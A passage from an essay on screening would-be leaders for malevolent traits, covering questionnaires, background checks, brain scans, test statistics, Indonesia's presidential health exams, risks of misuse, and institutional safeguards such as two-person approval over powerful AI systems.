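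Average ratings can also hide a dangerous person. Narcissists tend to divide opinion, so five colleagues might rate a man 10 out of 10 while five others rate him 2. His average would be 6, the same as a dull manager whom everyone rates 6. An employer would learn more by reading the worst reviews and talking to former subordinates whom the candidate did not name as references.

Background checks go further. For a top-secret clearance in the United States, investigators interview former spouses, colleagues, friends and neighbours, review psychiatric records and sometimes use a polygraph, which records bodily signs of stress during questioning. Evidence of twenty years of bad behaviour is hard to erase. But clearances are mainly meant to find people who might betray secrets, so they can miss someone who is very cruel but loyal and free of debt. They can also miss someone who has paid his victims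 to keep quiet.

The polygraph is a weak part of this process. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, passed two polygraph tests while spying for Moscow. In 2003 the US National Research Council considered a hypothetical group of 10,000 employees, ten of them spies. It calculated that a polygraph programme sensitive enough to catch eight of the spies would also wrongly flag about 1,600 loyal employees.

### Behavioural tests

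Behavioural tests measure what people do instead of what they say. In principle, candidates for a job or the presidency could be given the tasks used in research on sadism, such as putting live bugs in a coffee grinder or blasting another person with noise, but they would guess what was being tested. The measurements are also imprecise. Thomas and Egan found that everyday sadism is only moderately related to aggressive behaviour, so a single kind or cruel act is weak evidence of how sadistic someone is. Althaus and Baumann looked briefly at performance-based personality tests and found that the few that exist seem to have low validity.

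Secret tests are harder to cheat. Some police forces have an undercover officer hand in a wallet full of cash to see whether the officer on duty reports it all. To test for cruelty, an employer could hire an actor to play a junior assistant who makes an expensive mistake, and see how the candidate treats her when the two of them seem to be alone. Such tests are expensive, and they involve deceiving people who have done nothing wrong.

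A candidate who suspects that any stranger may be an actor can be polite to everyone until he gets the job. In the joy-of-destruction experiments, players destroyed money about four times as often when their victims could not tell whom to blame, which suggests that politeness during screening could hide a lot of malice. An employer also cannot test how a candidate would behave with complete power without giving him that power.

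### Brain and body measurements

Brain scans and bodily measurements rely on reactions that people find hard to control. An examiner might show a candidate pictures of people in pain while recording brain activity, pupil size or how strongly the candidate startles at a noise. Someone who showed pleasure, or no distress, would attract suspicion. Althaus and Baumann think such measures might be particularly hard to manipulate but would probably require substantial scientific progress.

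Low reliability is a serious problem for screening with brain scans. Elliott and colleagues (2020) combined 90 experiments that scanned people's brains during common tasks, and found an average test-retest reliability of about 0.4, where 1 would mean perfectly consistent results. A test that gives the same person very different scores a few months apart cannot be a good guide to their character. Researchers also need examples of malevolent people to develop the test, and the easiest to find are diagnosed psychopaths, who may differ from those who avoid diagnosis. A test that measures reactions to injuries could also wrongly flag a surgeon who has learned to stay calm at the sight of them.

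People can also cheat a brain scan. Ganis and colleagues (2011) used brain scans to detect lies and classified every participant correctly, but accuracy fell to 33% after they taught participants to make unnoticeable movements of their fingers and toes. The experiment didn't test for cruelty, but a candidate could similarly fake empathy by thinking about something sad when he saw a picture of an injured child.

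Combining several measures would help if their errors differed. But measures that are harder to fake tend to be less precise, so an employer may have to choose between a precise questionnaire that liars can pass and a scan that often gives wrong results for honest people.

### AI-based assessment

AI could read everything a candidate has written over twenty years, including messages he never expected an examiner to see. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026) covers attempts to measure psychology with language models, and cites a 2024 paper on identifying narcissism from people's texts. It also cites an older study of Facebook posts, in which a computer's estimates of ordinary traits such as extraversion correlated at roughly 0.4 with people's questionnaire answers. Today's models may do much better, but a model that matches a candidate's questionnaire answers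 could still miss his malevolence if he lied.

*What is malevolence?* asks whether advanced AI will allow better detection, and whether what people type to a language model could reveal who should lose access to it. People can be candid with a chatbot, so this kind of screening might work at first. But malevolent users would be careful what they typed once they knew about the screening, and everyone else would lose a good deal of privacy.

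Candidates can also cheat by having a language model write their emails, explain what a test measures and rehearse them for the interview. Models may be unreliable test subjects too. *Faking Good and Faking Bad in LLMs* (2026) deals with how they distort their answers about dark traits, which matters to anyone who wants to screen an AI with tests made for people.

### How much a test changes the odds

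Suppose 3% of candidates are malevolent, roughly the share of people who gave very dark answers on the dark factor website. Suppose also that a test catches 80% of them (its sensitivity) and passes 90% of everyone else (its specificity). Of 1,000 candidates, 30 are malevolent. The test flags 24 of these and 97 of the 970 others, so only about 20% of the people it flags are malevolent. It passes 879 people, of whom six, or about 0.7%, are malevolent.

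In general, if *π* is the share of candidates who are malevolent, *s* the sensitivity and *c* the specificity, the share of malevolent people among those who pass is

*π*(1 − *s*) / [*π*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *π*)*c*].

The result of screening depends heavily on how well the test works on skilled deceivers. A test that detects 80% of malevolent people among prisoners or student volunteers could detect only 20% among people clever enough to reach high office.

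| Test given to 1,000 candidates | Malevolent people flagged | Others flagged | Malevolent share of those flagged | Malevolent share of those passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 80% of malevolent people | 24 | 97 | 20% | 0.7% |
| Catches 20% of malevolent people | 6 | 97 | 6% | 2.7% |
| Two independent 80% tests, and a candidate must fail both | 19 | 10 | 66% | 1.1% |

Failing both tests is much stronger evidence against someone than failing one if the tests' errors are unrelated. Someone who can lie on one questionnaire can lie on another, so two questionnaires would achieve much less than a questionnaire and a good background check.

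The 97 false alarms matter less for some jobs than for others. A company with 50 suitable applicants for one very powerful post can turn away five harmless people and still fill the post well, though this is hard on them. A democracy loses more if a test excludes the candidate most voters want. The consequences of a bad result matter too. It would be outrageous to punish someone because of a test that is wrong about 80% of the people it flags, but reasonable to look more closely at their past.

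For rarer traits, almost everyone who tests positive lacks the trait. If one person in 100,000 would want extreme suffering for others, only about one in 12,500 of those flagged by the better test would. Yet excluding everyone it flagged would reduce the chance that a randomly chosen ruler was such a person from one in 100,000 to one in 450,000. A test can therefore help in choosing rulers even when it is nearly useless for judging a particular person.

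A poor test could do more harm than good by making people trust whoever passes. Reducing the malevolent share from 3% to 2.7% lowers the danger by about 11%. If colleagues became less watchful of people who passed, and this raised a malevolent leader's chance of doing serious harm by more than 12%, the test would increase the overall danger.

### How contemporaries judged dictators

Tests for malevolence may be needed because people have often failed to recognise it in dictators. Althaus and Baumann quote Churchill, who said that Chamberlain had been wrong to trust Hitler but added, "I don't think that I am wrong about Stalin". Truman also believed that Stalin would keep his agreements. The journalist Edgar Snow's *Red Star over China* (1937) gave a very flattering picture of Mao. George Bernard Shaw, Jean-Paul Sartre and Carl Jung were among the many intellectuals who praised dictators.

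Some of these remarks may have been diplomatic, since Churchill and Truman needed Stalin as an ally. Many other people saw the danger, but Althaus and Baumann argue that these suspicions were not common knowledge and others could dismiss them as slander. A trusted test might have given everyone the same evidence at the same time.

Evidence alone may not have been enough to keep Stalin from power. In January 1923 Lenin dictated a note that called Stalin too rude and proposed removing him as the party's general secretary. Senior Communists heard the note after Lenin died the next year, but they kept Stalin. Several of them wanted his help against Trotsky, so a bad result on a test for malevolence might not have changed their minds either.

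Some followers may prefer a ruthless leader. *(Don't) fear the bad leader* (Metz, 2025) disputes the idea that bad leadership comes only from a leader's pathology and that followers are passive conformists. If supporters want someone who will hurt their enemies, a positive test for malevolence could win a candidate votes.

### Who would run the tests

Indonesia already has doctors examine its presidential candidates' mental health. The election commission's guide for the 2024 election, *Pedoman Teknis Pemeriksaan Kesehatan Bakal Calon Presiden dan Wakil Presiden* (KPU, 2023), provides for psychiatric and psychological examinations and an MRI scan of the head, and lists the MMPI personality test among the methods. The examiners cannot belong to a political party or be a candidate's personal doctors. But the guide is about whether candidates can observe, analyse, make decisions and communicate,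 all of which a calm sadist can do.

Control over the examination has changed. According to The Jakarta Post's *Presidential, VP hopefuls can be replaced if unfit* (2018), only a team from the national medical association and an army hospital could declare a candidate unfit in 2018, and the candidate's party could then nominate someone else. Under the 2023 guide, the commission selects a hospital, and the head of that hospital appoints the team. The medical association had been a partner since 2004, but VOI's *IDI* reported that the commission had not yet involved it for the 2024 election.

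Tempo's *Presidential Election* (2023) describes candidates taking the examination at an army hospital in October 2023. One of the three presidential candidates, Prabowo Subianto, was defence minister at the time, and he won. Even honest examiners would struggle to convince a suspicious public that they were independent in that situation.

Disputes over fitness can also reach court. The Constitutional Court of Indonesia's *Central Mamberamo KPU* (2025) describes a case in which the losing side argued that a candidate for regent, the head of a local government, was mentally and physically unfit. The election commission said he was fit. The agency that supervises elections had asked the commission for his health documents but did not receive them, and it dropped the matter.

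A test for malevolence would need examiners whom neither the government nor the candidates could appoint, pay or dismiss. The examiners would also need to use the same procedure for everyone and let candidates appeal. It would be hard to keep the details of the test secret enough to prevent cheating but open enough for outsiders to check.

Powerful people would have little reason to take such a test unless someone could withhold something they wanted. A law could require the test for anyone running for office, and a board could require it before appointing a chief executive. Candidates might also volunteer in order to look trustworthy, which would make anyone who refused look suspicious. But a founder who controls his company's board could refuse and keep his position, and a dictator could order a passing result.

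Demand for testing has been weak even where it is possible. Althaus and Baumann suggest that people overestimate their ability to recognise malevolence, and that companies and parties sometimes benefit from a ruthless leader. They add that the tests could be useful without becoming universal, because a few companies or government departments could start using them.

### Misuse and unfairness

A government could use tests for malevolence to get rid of its opponents. Soviet psychiatrists diagnosed dissidents with "sluggish schizophrenia", whose supposed symptoms included a wish to reform society, and locked them up. A vague definition of bad character would make this abuse easy to repeat. In a 2022 regulation on mental examinations for certain jobs and offices, the Indonesian Ministry of Health defines personality disorder to include disturbances of cooperation, integrity and attitude. A ruler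 could apply that definition to almost anyone who disagreed with him.

Psychiatric judgements of political figures have caused trouble in democracies too. In 1964 the American magazine *Fact* asked psychiatrists whether Barry Goldwater, the Republican candidate for president, was psychologically fit for the office. Of the 2,417 who replied, 1,189 said he was not, although they had not examined him. He sued the magazine's publisher and won. In 1973 the American Psychiatric Association adopted the Goldwater rule, under which it is unethical for psychiatrists to give a professional opinion on a public figure without examining the person and getting proper authorisation.

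The American Psychiatric Association's Goldwater rule bars psychiatrists from giving a professional opinion on a public figure without an examination and the person's consent. Candidates can agree to be examined and to have the result published, so the rule mainly protects those who refuse, who may be the most worrying. But if psychiatrists diagnosed politicians from television, their own politics would probably affect their conclusions, and the public would soon stop trusting them. Journalists can still investigate and report whether a candidate has abused his staff without a diagnosis.

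Screening may also be unfair to people who have dark traits but behave well. Nobody chooses their genes or upbringing, and someone who feels little empathy may have treated others decently all their life on principle. Althaus and Baumann acknowledge this objection, but point out that employers already select for intelligence, which people don't choose either. That reply is weaker when an employer judges someone by a brain scan instead of their conduct.

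Stigma could make the tests less effective. *What is malevolence?* argues that if people treat any dark trait as proof of an evil character, everyone will hide their faults and nobody will want to raise suspicions about a colleague. Someone who thinks there is a 30% chance that a colleague has highly elevated dark traits could keep him away from a powerful job without condemning him.

### Screening brain emulations and embryos

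Althaus and Baumann also consider technologies that could change who exists in the future, such as whole brain emulation (mind uploading). The first people uploaded might have enormous influence, because their copies could multiply quickly and do much of the world's work. Screening them for malevolence would therefore be unusually valuable.

Suppose ten people are the first to be copied. If 3% of candidates are malevolent and nobody is screened, there is a 26% chance that at least one of the ten is malevolent. The test that catches 80% of malevolent people lowers this to about 7%, and the one that catches 20% lowers it only to 24%. Any mistake would be repeated in every copy. Althaus and Baumann also warn that competition could later change which emulations become common, even if none of the first were malevolent.

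Brain emulation might allow better tests, because examiners could put a copy of the person being screened in a convincing simulation of absolute power and watch what it did. But if emulations can feel, the copy would be an unwilling experimental subject, and any realistically simulated victims might suffer too.

The other technology is embryo selection. Parents using in vitro fertilisation can sometimes choose between several embryos, and polygenic scores can inform that choice by adding up the small effects of many genetic variants to predict a trait. Althaus and Baumann estimate that genes account for about 30–50% of the variation in adult personality. They argue that selecting against malevolent traits would be important if genetic enhancement happens, though they do not advocate it. In their view, this would be especially important if parents also select for very high intelligence, since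 an extremely intelligent sadist would be far more dangerous than an ordinary one.

They suggest avoiding only embryos with very high scores for dark traits, such as the top 1%, without changing the average much. This would achieve little if the scores predicted the traits poorly. If a score explained 5% of the variation in a trait and every parent used it, rejecting the top 1% would reduce the number of people more than three standard deviations above average by only about 5%. Better scores would require genetic data from millions of people who had also answered questions about their dark traits. Althaus and Baumann suggested in 2020 that the genetic testing company 23andMe could collect such data. The company filed for bankruptcy in 2025, which led to a dispute over who would control its customers' data.

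Embryo selection is also slow. A child selected as an embryo in 2026 would turn 35 in about 2062, and people may have decided who controls advanced AI long before then.

The political dangers are much larger than this small benefit. A dictatorship could select against independence and rebellion by calling them "antisocial tendencies", and the rich could use the technology to entrench their position. People have committed atrocities in the name of breeding better humans. The traits selected against can also be useful in moderation, and a population with no suspicion or ambition might be easy to exploit. Althaus and Baumann conclude that public advocacy of genetic selection against malevolence would probably be premature.

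### Buhler's two warnings

*Sadism and s-risks from first principles* gives two reasons why trying to reduce the influence of sadists could backfire. The first is that publicity could give someone the idea of creating suffering on an astronomical scale out of sadism, which seems very unlikely to happen by default. It could also give sadists reasons to seek control of AI. Buhler allows that publicity might instead persuade people that sadism is horrible and help those with sadistic tendencies to overcome them.

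Nobody has measured either effect. The first seems more likely to come from detailed torture scenarios than from rules about hiring and background checks, which don't need to mention torture. Reformers could therefore avoid much of this danger by talking about abuse of power in general.

Buhler also warns that reducing sadism could increase other risks. If sadism tends to go with traits that make civilisations destroy themselves or lose control of their future, removing sadists would increase the number of powerful agents that survive. This could lead to more conflicts, some of which could cause vast suffering. Reducing sadism might also have side effects that nobody has thought of.

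This warning is logically sound but gives little practical guidance, since almost anything that helps humanity survive could also increase the number of agents who might one day fight. Someone who cares only about preventing suffering has to take it seriously, but people who also value survival will count helping humanity survive as a benefit.

### Measures that need no diagnosis

Institutions can restrain malevolent people without identifying them. Althaus and Baumann accept that the separation of powers, checks and balances, and democracy already do this. They add that choosing leaders by lottery would at least keep malevolent people from being more common in office than in the population, although good selection could make them less common.

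Dividing authority can reduce the risk more than a good test does. Suppose a powerful AI will carry out a drastic order only if two people approve it, and each has an independent 3% chance of being malevolent. If people who aren't malevolent would never approve a malevolent order, such an order succeeds only if both are malevolent, and the chance of that is 0.09%. A single ruler who had passed the better test would still have a 0.7% chance of being malevolent.

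That advantage depends on people standing up to each other. If a decent person gives in to a malevolent partner half the time, the risk rises to 3%, the same as with one untested ruler, because adding a second person roughly doubles the chance that someone in power is malevolent. Milgram's experiment suggests that many people would give in. The two people need separate employers and secure jobs, so that neither can threaten the other.

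Protecting whistleblowers makes it easier to act on what people see a leader do. *What is malevolence?* suggests setting up bodies to receive complaints, paying legal costs and offering prizes, with precautions against false accusations. Its example is Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and risked losing valuable shares by refusing to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. Whistleblowers can also report fanatics, and leaders who became cruel only after taking office, whom an earlier personality test would have missed. But reports help only if someone acts on them, and there will be fewer human witnesses as AI replaces staff.

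Computer security stops people from stealing an AI model or secretly changing whom it obeys. A company can limit who may copy the model, require two people to approve every change and keep records that neither of them can alter. These measures work against a malevolent engineer or a foreign spy without anyone having to assess their character, but they do not restrain a chief executive who has the authority to give the orders openly.

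An AI that refuses to help anyone seize power could restrain the chief executive too, but whoever controls the AI's training could remove the refusal. This safeguard therefore depends on keeping the training secure and dividing authority over it.

All of these measures depend on people, such as those who approve orders, investigate complaints and decide what an AI will refuse to do. Screening these people can make the measures more reliable. In the example with two people, where a decent person gives in half the time, choosing both with the better test would reduce the risk from 3% to 0.7%. The test that catches only 20% of malevolent people would reduce it only to 2.7%.

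Screening is most useful early in a career, when former subordinates have less to fear from a candidate and a rejection does him less harm. It could begin with reference calls, which don't require brain scans or a new theory of personality. For example, a board choosing who could approve changes to a powerful AI could call ten people of its own choosing who had worked under each candidate, and ask how he treated someone who could do nothing for him.
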